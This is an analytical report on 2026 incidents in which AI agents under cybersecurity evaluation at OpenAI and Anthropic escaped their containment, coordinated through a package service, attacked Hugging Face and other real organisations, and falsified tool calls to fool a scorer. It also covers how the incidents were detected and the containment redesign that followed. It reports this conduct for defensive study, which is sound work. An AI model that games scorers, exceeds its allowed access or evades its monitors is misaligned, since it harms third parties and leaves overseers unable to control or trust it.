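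The shared credential made these problems worse. It let agents write to Artifactory, so they did not need to exploit a vulnerability to set up the first message board. In late June it also gave them a starting point for obtaining administrator rights. It undermined one of OpenAI's aims as well, because a log entry under a credential shared by many runs does not by itself identify the run responsible.

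OpenAI removed the credential from new runs on 5 and 6 July, blocked the faults it knew about and rebuilt the service. But sandboxes could still contact a service that had internet access, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again and had set up another board. Removing a shared credential also achieves little if the service still accepts some requests without identifying the sender.

### Runs that found each other

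OpenAI launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents from 7 July, and each was supposed to work alone. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the board, where they sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells.

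Once the runs could communicate, a limit on any one run no longer limited the total effort. The agent that started the main board gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. That agent then assigned work to many others. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, so that the rest could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The agents also got in each other's way, and METR could not always tell whether the coordination was helping or distracting them.

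On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had stored in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping all the earlier runs would not have prevented this, because ending a run did not remove what it had stored. When agents share notes, a test score also no longer measures what one agent can do.

Agents posted instructions on the board as well as information. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure, but it proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. This is close to indirect prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent working on the same test. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

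OpenAI attributes part of this behaviour to training. It trains its models to delegate and communicate through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. The model behind most of the attack was also being trained while the first message board and the unintended internet access existed. A weak sandbox during training may therefore have taught the model habits that the evaluation sandbox had to contain.

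### Tasks that no model had solved

Agents first turned to Artifactory when they could not complete their tasks. On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a way to do it and eventually tried, without success, to reach the internet through Artifactory.

ExploitGym contained many tasks that may have had the same effect. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, for which none of its models had ever produced a correct answer. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than forty times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

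An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible. ExploitGym's developers, whom METR cites, estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, well over 198. Part of the gap may exist because models found the right flag by another method, which would count as a correct answer.

The 93% figure is strong evidence that hard tasks were involved, but it doesn't show whether the difficulty itself or the extra time led agents to the board. An agent stops once it solves its task, so a harder task also gives it longer to explore its surroundings. OpenAI reports that an agent's chance of joining the board could rise with both task difficulty and the amount of reasoning it did. Either way, a smaller budget or an accepted way to report a broken task would probably have ended many of these runs before the agents found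 the board.

### A model that left its task

ExploitGym's instructions told each agent to use only the intended vulnerability and warned that any other method would fail. METR found that agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside the task, but this very rarely changed what they did. A few refused to take part, and others objected only to particular actions. For example, when one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering.

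In July, OpenAI said the models had been after test solutions, but METR concluded that most agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how to get past that check.

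OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. OpenAI's August account includes this mistake but still lists the search for solutions as a primary driver. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answer keys would not have removed the motive METR describes.

METR has weaker evidence for the agents' motives than for their number. It examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and recorded every motive each one expressed. Of these, 97 gave information about the scorer or access to it as a motive, 89 gave solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 gave helping other agents. When METR looked for a single main motive, it was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or other agents' records for 30%. AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did this sorting, and METR had no time to check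 it closely. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

The investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important except where the report notes it. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs.

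At least 96 of the transcripts, around 7%, contain tool calls that agents had falsified, so that the transcript shows one command while a different one ran. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified calls METR found in transcripts OpenAI had supplied, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. Investigators should compare an agent's transcript with records from the services it contacted.

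Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, told Ramesh (2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*) that OpenAI was wrong to rely on a fixed assessment of the model's intent from the start of the test. He argued that a long-running task should be reassessed whenever the agent acquires a new capability. That rule is sensible whatever OpenAI had assessed beforehand, because the team had approved runs without internet access, and that approval no longer applied once an agent had gained access.

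### The redesigned containment

In its plan of 26 August, OpenAI assumes that an agent may gain control of a run, a service or a whole machine. The plan requires high-risk and untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the cluster of machines that hosts it. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that sandboxes can still contact. It also plans to test all these protections repeatedly.

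| Failed assumption | OpenAI's change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking direct access blocks all access. | The two network layers must block indirect as well as direct internet access for high-risk runs. | Some of these runs may still use a cached internet service. |
| The package service only delivers packages. | OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment and is hardening other services. | Any replacement becomes part of the trusted computing base. |
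| Many runs can safely share one credential. | OpenAI took the shared credential out of new runs in July. | The August plan sets no rule that each run must have its own. |
| Separate runs are independent. | Virtual machines isolate code from its host, and unauthorised contact between runs will trigger an escalation. | Any shared service that stores data can still carry messages. |
| Agents can solve the tasks as intended. | New training rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. | OpenAI says the scale of training makes it difficult to ensure that every task is solvable. |
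| A model under test stays within its task. | OpenAI is expanding alignment training and the monitoring of agents' reasoning. | A model may still leave its task, so the other protections have to hold. |

Virtual machines alone would not have prevented the July intrusion. The route to the internet ran through a service the sandboxes were allowed to use, and a virtual machine with the same permission would have had the same route. Stronger isolation from the host still matters, because some agents took control of the machine running their container, but the network layers and the treatment of supporting services address the main failure more directly.

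In May, agents in another research workload used OpenAI's earlier web cache and credentials they had found online to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI says it now allows high-risk runs to use a cached internet service only for specific workflows. This reduces the number of runs that can reach the internet indirectly, but each of those runs still depends on the cache to prevent agents from changing anything outside the sandbox.

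A second network layer also adds protection only if no single account or flaw can disable both. The agents that took over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure on 19 July obtained many credentials, including some for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI now wants technical controls that stop a run or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. A team copying the design should also check who can administer each layer and where those administrators' credentials are kept.

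OpenAI argues that testing security properties once is not enough, because production systems change quickly and people accidentally open gaps. It is developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack the environment. Two good tests for this sandbox would be trying to reach the internet through every permitted service and trying to pass a message from one run to another. Neither needs an advanced model, and a small team could write simple versions of both.

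OpenAI lists these measures under "Changes made", but some were still in progress in late August. These included the more autonomous testing and part of the work on supporting services. Some research had begun to resume under the new controls, while other work was waiting for further upgrades.

### Containment failure or alignment failure

Many security specialists read the incident as a failure of containment. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that nobody can list everything a frontier model might try, but people can control a boundary enforced from outside the model. Much of the evidence supports this reading. A human intruder inside one of these sandboxes could have benefited from the same shared credential and connected service. OpenAI agrees that such agents do not fundamentally change how intrusions work, and that restricting privileges and separating systems remain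 vital.

Other accounts focus on the agents' behaviour. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* describes an agent pursuing its objective far beyond what the researchers intended. This is a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people want. OpenAI identifies four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It also found that out-of-bounds probing of the environment increased during one of the training runs behind the main model, and had sometimes been rewarded. A stronger sandbox would have contained this tendency but not removed it.

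Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* cites Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves, as here, and a "rogue AI" that has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control. Although the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, METR's findings mostly support placing the incident in the milder category of alignment failure, because the agents were trying to pass a test and aimed their deception at its scorer.

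OpenAI describes misalignment, missing safeguards and flaws in the package service as factors in the incident. The blogger thezvi, in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, adds that supervision failed, because the agents operated for days without human monitoring.

A later OpenAI experiment suggests why neither kind of repair is enough alone. Giving the models the instructions and harness from OpenAI's products could cut their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Even if they hold, one per cent of the 1,200 agents on the board would be 12, and the main board began with a message from a single agent. As long as runs can share what they find, one run that leaves its task may be enough to open a route for the others.

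OpenAI builds both the model and the sandbox boundary, so it can work on either. A company that rents a model can choose the model's instructions but cannot retrain it. The company should therefore assume in its threat model that some runs will stray from their assigned task, and list the protections that would still work when they do.

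## How OpenAI and Hugging Face detected and handled the intrusion

OpenAI had at least three chances to notice what its agents were doing before they reached Hugging Face. Each time, staff saw part of the problem, but nobody put the parts together. Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days, without knowing where the intruder came from. The account of OpenAI's side comes almost entirely from OpenAI itself, because METR's investigation did not cover the company's response.

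### Two early signals

By 26 May, agents in training had used Artifactory, the package service, to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed unauthorized internet access and saw an agent using the message board, where agents were leaving each other messages. OpenAI does not report what the team did next or whom it told.

The second signal came on 27 June, when a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into the network. Although the responders had now worked out most of what was happening, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped.

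OpenAI does not give the staff's reasons. They may have thought the activity was a normal part of a hacking test, although OpenAI's own network was not among the targets. They also did not know that agents had obtained administrator access to Artifactory the evening before, which OpenAI discovered only on 5 July. Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would have meant losing some test results, but letting it run gave the agents another week with that access.

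### Why the July repair missed the cause

On 5 July, after agents had overloaded Artifactory, another alert led responders to open a security incident. They found an administrator-level compromise, including an unauthorised account and added software that could run commands. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt service running by 01:16 UTC on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to Artifactory's developer that day and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

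This was a fast and fairly conventional response to a compromised server. If the intruder had been human, responders would also have asked who had got in and whether that person could return. But the intruder was OpenAI's own evaluation, and OpenAI restarted it two days after finding the damage. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came up.

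According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board at that point and did not see the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI doesn't explain why the finding did not reach the leaders, but it says that agents' behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A software vulnerability clearly belongs to the security team, but messages between test runs could also concern the researchers who study the model, so each group may have left the messages to the other.

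The clean-up may have made the pattern harder to see. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists deleting the messages among the repairs. Investigators probably still had a copy in the preserved storage, but staff looking at the rebuilt service would not have seen the old board. A playbook for this kind of repair should require somebody to read the agents' messages before the evaluation restarts.

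### Hugging Face finds an intruder

Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face production server early on Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says only that the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. If so, defenders were responding before the activity ended on Monday 13 July, and Hugging Face most likely detected the intrusion that day. Detection would then have come about two days after the first data extraction, whereas OpenAI's next alert came more than eleven days after its agents had regained internet access.

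Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and the connection between several signals revealed the compromise. According to the security training organisation SANS, describing the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, the early probing produced low-confidence signals, each too weak to escalate. Anyone judging them separately could have dismissed them all. OpenAI's observations in May and June were stronger than these early signals, but they too would have been more alarming if considered together.

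SANS also recommends planting fake credentials and servers, which an agent cannot easily distinguish from real ones. Legitimate users have no reason to use them, so even a single use strongly suggests an intrusion. OpenAI's August plan includes tripwires of this kind.

The timing probably helped the intruder. About two-thirds of its actions fell on Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekend cover had been thinner. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July also all fell on weekends.

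Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials. It began replacing other credentials as a precaution and advised users to replace their access tokens. It also hired outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

### Reconstructing the intrusion

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, covers 17,613 logged actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face used its own analysis agents to reconstruct the order of events from the log, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from what the company took to be decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

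Hugging Face had first tried frontier models from commercial providers. The analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The agents under investigation had been running with OpenAI's equivalent filters switched off, though Hugging Face did not know that yet. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers. This also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

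Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and vet a self-hosted model before they need one. A small company that can't run a model of that size could at least test its usual provider's model on a harmless sample of attack logs and ask what access the provider offers to incident responders.

The log was also misleading in places. According to Cloud Security Alliance findings summarised in iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*, the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, probably because parallel copies lost track of one another. They also followed skilful moves with malformed commands, filled logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, and left strings from the benchmark in search records. These habits convinced Hugging Face's defenders that they were dealing with agents rather than a person.

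Hugging Face's early reference to decoys implies that the intruder was trying to mislead investigators. SANS instead describes an adversary that unintentionally produces large amounts of false evidence, such as benchmark code that looked like a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence). Investigators who assume deliberate deception could waste time looking for a purpose behind gibberish.

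SANS concludes that rebuilding from clean copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly hallucinated. That is good advice for restoring machines. But a company still needs to reconstruct the attack to learn which credentials to revoke and whose data the intruder saw, so Hugging Face was right to both rebuild and reconstruct.

### A disclosure without a known source

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know which model had powered the agents. It suggested either a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an unrestricted open-weight model. Both guesses were wrong, although the company had correctly noticed that the attacker's software seemed to come from security research. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, described a shift from AI-assisted hacking to AI-led operations. Hugging Face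 published a detailed timeline on 27 July. By then it believed the whole intrusion had been an attempt to cheat an evaluation, according to a summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Neither company realised for another three days that they were investigating the same agents. OpenAI's responders had already caught agents in a hacking test using Artifactory as a stepping stone, so a report of an attack by an unidentified swarm of agents should have prompted the company to check its own agents.

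Hugging Face might have been able to help OpenAI. It had extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and account names that reveal an intrusion, but Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) noted that it had not published them. It later told OpenAI that the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory service appeared in its evidence. If it already had that name on 17 July, sharing it privately could have connected the two investigations then. Publishing such details can warn an attacker, but sharing them confidentially with a large customer carries less risk.

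### From the alert to the first stop

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised its next alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, 22 days after the port sweep. It was just after 5 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The alert flagged unusual use of identities connected with Artifactory, and nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. The table shows what happened next, using OpenAI's timings.

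| Time (UTC) | Time since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | By now agents have stolen access tokens, and they use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets. |
| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take control of the machine that runs Artifactory's container. |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account in Artifactory. |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
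| 00:55 on 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the administrator account. |

OpenAI says it stopped the evaluations shortly after investigating the alert, but doesn't explain how responders spent the five and a half hours. They may have needed the time to connect the unusual calls with a particular evaluation. During that time, the agents extended their access well beyond Artifactory and obtained credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, so the delay put the responders' source of evidence at risk.

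Responders could have revoked the identities named in the alert before finding out that the evaluation was using them, although this would have interrupted some legitimate work.

### Matching credentials

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders examined files from an outside storage account that agents had used during the attack. They found credentials belonging to Hugging Face and asked the company to replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them during its own incident response. As Willison points out, this is how OpenAI learned that its agents were behind the breach it had read about four days earlier.

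Several attackers can use the same stolen credential, so the match alone did not prove that the two companies had the same intruder. But Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's Artifactory address and the same storage account in its evidence, which made a coincidence very unlikely. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

The request to Hugging Face was an ordinary containment step, but it also solved the investigation. Responders who find another organisation's credential should contact that organisation immediately, even if they do not yet know how the credential got there. The organisation can revoke the credential and may know something about the theft.

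### Containment and the missing checkpoint

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI terminated six pods (groups of containers) that its models had created. It disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had set up. Later that day it blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere and cut the research environment's outside connections.

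By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all work using the family of internal research models was shut down, and the company had locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack, along with models derived from it. The staff report was wrong, because another checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family stayed in use until OpenAI shut it down on 29 July. Staff may have missed it because it had received little traffic.

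OpenAI had to find the pods, repositories and accounts during the emergency before it could shut them down, because agents had created them without permission. A list of the administrator accounts that should exist, kept where agents could not edit it, would have let OpenAI find unauthorised accounts by comparing the list with the accounts that did exist. Running that comparison every few minutes could have revealed the first unauthorised account in June.

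OpenAI's own staff had presumably created the checkpoint, so it called for a different list. An inventory of models should include every saved version and derived model, the jobs that use each one, and a person who can stop those jobs. Searching only for busy models would miss rarely used checkpoints, which may be just as capable. A small company that rents its model has no checkpoints to find, but it can still have a forgotten scheduled task or an old test server that runs an agent.

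OpenAI was more cautious about restarting than it had been on 7 July. ExploitGym stayed off, and the lower-risk cyber evaluations needed separate clearance. Each kind of work now needs individual approval from staff and is subject to restrictions on its environment and network.

### The revised protocol

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. In its August report, it therefore adds a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The table lists the protocol's main parts and the decisions they might have changed.

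| Part of the protocol | What OpenAI plans | Where it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | A list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs, with a response for each level | In May, when a team saw both kinds of behaviour |
| Named owners | A more specific statement of which safety, security and other teams must take part | In early July, when leaders did not know about the message board |
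| Decision rights | Clearer authority to pause or end activity, isolate systems, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve restoration | On 27 June, when on-call staff advised against stopping, and on 7 July, when evaluations resumed |
| Default to pause | A pause unless staff can conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false | On 19 July, when the first stop took more than five hours |

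Much of this was still a plan in August. OpenAI listed the protocol under "Changes made", but it was still developing the severity triggers and had not yet specified the teams. The owners it promises to name are teams, so each team needs a person on duty who can answer a page at five on a Sunday morning and has the authority to act.

The severity triggers may be the most valuable part, because they would remove a judgement that staff got wrong. If unauthorised coordination always required escalation, the June responders would have had to involve more senior staff once they identified the message board, without first deciding whether it was dangerous. No list of triggers can cover every behaviour in advance, so staff also need permission to escalate something that merely seems odd.

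OpenAI says the protocol will clarify who may approve restoration, but does not specify what evidence that person should require. The decision on 7 July was weak in this respect, because staff had fixed the known faults without establishing why agents had attacked the service. A pause in June would have achieved little if evaluations had resumed on the same basis.

### The default to pause

OpenAI's expanded monitoring of chains of thought is meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. The most severe alerts page a responder at any hour, and the responder can end the experiment. If the paged teams cannot conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds to the alert.

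On 19 July, both limits together would have required a pause by 13:03 UTC, an hour and forty minutes before the agents read the stored secrets. This holds only if the alert would have counted as severe and the rule covers alerts from the security monitoring tool, which OpenAI does not make clear. A team copying the rule should apply it to every source of serious alerts.

The June alert correctly reported a port sweep, and responders found its source, but they mistakenly treated the activity as acceptable once they could explain it. Staff under pressure might do the same under the new rule and mark an alert as false because the activity came "only" from an evaluation. The protocol should define a false alert as one where the activity did not happen or somebody had authorised it, so that an explanation alone is not enough to keep a run going.

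False alarms are the main drawback of pausing by default, and OpenAI did not give a rate for them in its August report. Suppose an evaluation launches 30,000 agents, and the monitor wrongly raises a severe alert for one agent in 10,000. Staff would receive about three false alarms, which is tolerable. At one in 1,000, they would receive about thirty, which would take 15 hours to investigate at half an hour each. Tired staff would probably start dismissing alerts after a glance, and researchers would press for a higher alert threshold.

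The disruption from a pause also depends on how much activity it stops. OpenAI's rule covers "the relevant activity", which could mean a single agent or a whole evaluation. In July, pausing one agent would have left about 1,200 others on the message board. Pausing every run that shared the package service would have been effective but much more disruptive. One compromise is to shut off the shared service first and let isolated runs continue without it, though runs that need to install packages would fail.

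Pauses are less disruptive when the harness can freeze a run and resume it later without losing its work. OpenAI would also benefit from recording the cause of every false alarm, because a few badly designed tasks may produce most of them.

For severe alerts during tests of hacking ability, pausing by default is worth these drawbacks. A pause on 27 June would have delayed some measurements. Continuing led to an outage and a rebuild within nine days. In the evaluations that followed, the models being tested broke into another company, and OpenAI ended up shutting down a family of models. For a coding agent with no credentials and no network connection, a false alarm would be more disruptive relative to the risk, and a team might reasonably let the run continue while someone investigates.

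### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have detected the initial activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible if the system reads chains of thought, because the agents discussed their cheating openly in their reasoning and, as METR found, did not seem to try to hide it there.

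But OpenAI made the claim after it knew what the agents had done, and a familiar incident is easier to detect than a new one. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the same system would have raised that week. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested the claim, since METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to confirm it.

A day's warning might also have come too late for a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Agents were running code in that customer's application by 08:30 UTC on 9 July, and the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server came at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. A page exactly one day before that leak would have been about 20 hours too late for the customer. OpenAI's "more than a day" may mean considerably more, but OpenAI doesn't say when the hypothetical page would have been sent.

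Even if the monitoring had paged staff early, they might not have stopped the evaluation. On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they received a genuine alert, traced it to the right evaluation and let that evaluation continue. The monitoring would therefore have helped only in combination with the default to pause.

OpenAI could test both with material it already has. It could mix transcripts from July with transcripts of ordinary runs, ask on-call staff who had not worked on the incident to respond to the resulting alerts, and publish how many of the July runs they missed and how many harmless runs they paused. An outside group such as METR could choose the transcripts, preferably including some that show kinds of misbehaviour OpenAI did not see in July.

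## Anthropic's outside cybersecurity tests: isolation that was assumed but absent

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records for similar cases. It found that its Claude models had attacked real organisations from a test environment that should have had no internet connection. The connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside testing partner whose environment was used for the tests.

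### Who was responsible for what

The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. Like OpenAI in its July evaluation, Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring it applies to released versions, though the models kept their usual safety training. The test infrastructure had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, which limited what a test could do to Anthropic but did not protect other organisations if the network was open.

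The two companies divided the work roughly as follows.

| Part of the test | Who held it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, target machines and network | Irregular | The environment had a working internet connection. |
| Instructions to the model | Anthropic | They told the model that it had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. |
| Harness, including the command for giving up | Anthropic | In one incident the command did not work. |
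| Review of transcripts and network logs | Either company could have done more | Neither noticed the connection or the attacks at the time. |
| Stopping a run | Anthropic's reports name nobody | Nobody stopped any of the runs that attacked outsiders. |

Anthropic relied on the network being isolated, but Irregular controlled the network and did not write the sentence telling the model that the network was closed. When two companies share an assumption in this way, one needs to check it and show the other the result, and apparently there was no such check.

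At the time, Anthropic was working on its security through a company-wide effort that began in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that this work overlooked evaluations, especially outside ones. The company watched some high-risk tests live but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

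### What the models did to outsiders

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. They involved seven runs and four models.

| Model | Consequences | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs of one test, the model attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and user data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. | In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding. |
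| Claude Mythos 5 | The model published a malicious package in the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | The session timed out while the model was preparing another package. |
| An internal research model | The model tried to enter several unrelated systems and gained access to one. | The model recognised a real company and stopped. |
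| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model took administrator control of a third party's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information. | The model used up its budget. |

The research model was the only one that stopped because it recognised that its target was real. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so somebody checking the network log every few hours could probably have cut most of them short. The Python registry's security systems did better than either company's reviews, removing the package in less than an hour.

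### How a false instruction affected the models and the reviewers

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had believed they had no internet access, as they had been told, and so mistook the real systems they reached for parts of the exercise. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure".

In its September assessment, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about what the models believed, because it had based them on the models' own statements. It then ran experiments on the first three incidents, and the results differed between models.

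The false instruction gave Mythos 5 an excuse to call the internet a simulation, and it kept doing so. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the run, without the rest of the context, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in around 45% of restarts, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet kept it from publishing by its original route.

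By contrast, when Anthropic interrupted Opus 4.7's run to ask, the model said 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it was authorised to access the company's system. Asked who had authorised it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. A notice on the company's system forbidding access cut the share of restarts in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. For this model, the missing list of permitted targets mattered more than the false statement about the network. The early Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, but assumed that whatever it reached was part of the exercise.

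Reviewers were probably also less vigilant because they believed the range was sealed. If a test contains only invented companies, reviewers expect to see attacks in the transcript and have little reason to examine them closely. Anthropic acknowledges that a range of fictional scenarios may appear low-risk for this reason.

An automated reviewer can make the same mistake. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after a run, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But removing the reasoning would have hidden the problem in the research model's run, which the monitor flagged only because the model had described the harm in its reasoning. A team could run the monitor with and without the reasoning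 and compare the results with a network log, which does not depend on the model's or the monitor's assumptions about the network.

### The search through old transcripts

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By 24 July it had identified the first three incidents. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and the three affected organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had detected the activity. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its report on 30 July.

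Anthropic stopped its own tests quickly but took four days to tell Irregular, the company that ran the environment, which other developers were also using. *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Irregular notified OpenAI of a similar incident on 29 July. An OpenAI model that had been told it had no internet access had exploited a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. This closely resembles the Opus 4.7 incident, though neither company names the site. Meta and Google also disclosed incidents in tests involving Irregular. Because a fault in a shared environment can affect every customer, Anthropic would have done better to call Irregular on 23 July, before it knew the details.

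The July review covered 141,006 runs, six of which involved attacks on real organisations. That is about one in 23,500, but the figure is little help in estimating how often a model misbehaves on an open network, because Anthropic does not report how many of the runs had a connection.

The incidents with known dates went unnoticed for weeks or months. The earliest of the first three happened in April, about three months before the review. Casar (2026), a letter to Anthropic from US Representative Greg Casar, places the research model's incident in June, which would mean it went unnoticed for three to eight weeks. Anthropic does not date the Mythos 5 incident separately. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January and came to light in August, about seven months later.

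The first review missed the January incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic had used an agent because it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff found those runs while collecting transcripts for METR, which had investigated OpenAI's incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A scan for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

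The second search was better designed because it started from evidence of a connection rather than from a list of tests that might have had one. Complete network logs would have been even better, because a transcript records only what the harness passed to and from the model.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had an incident in which the network worked as intended. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also arranged for the developers' cyber classifiers to be switched off.

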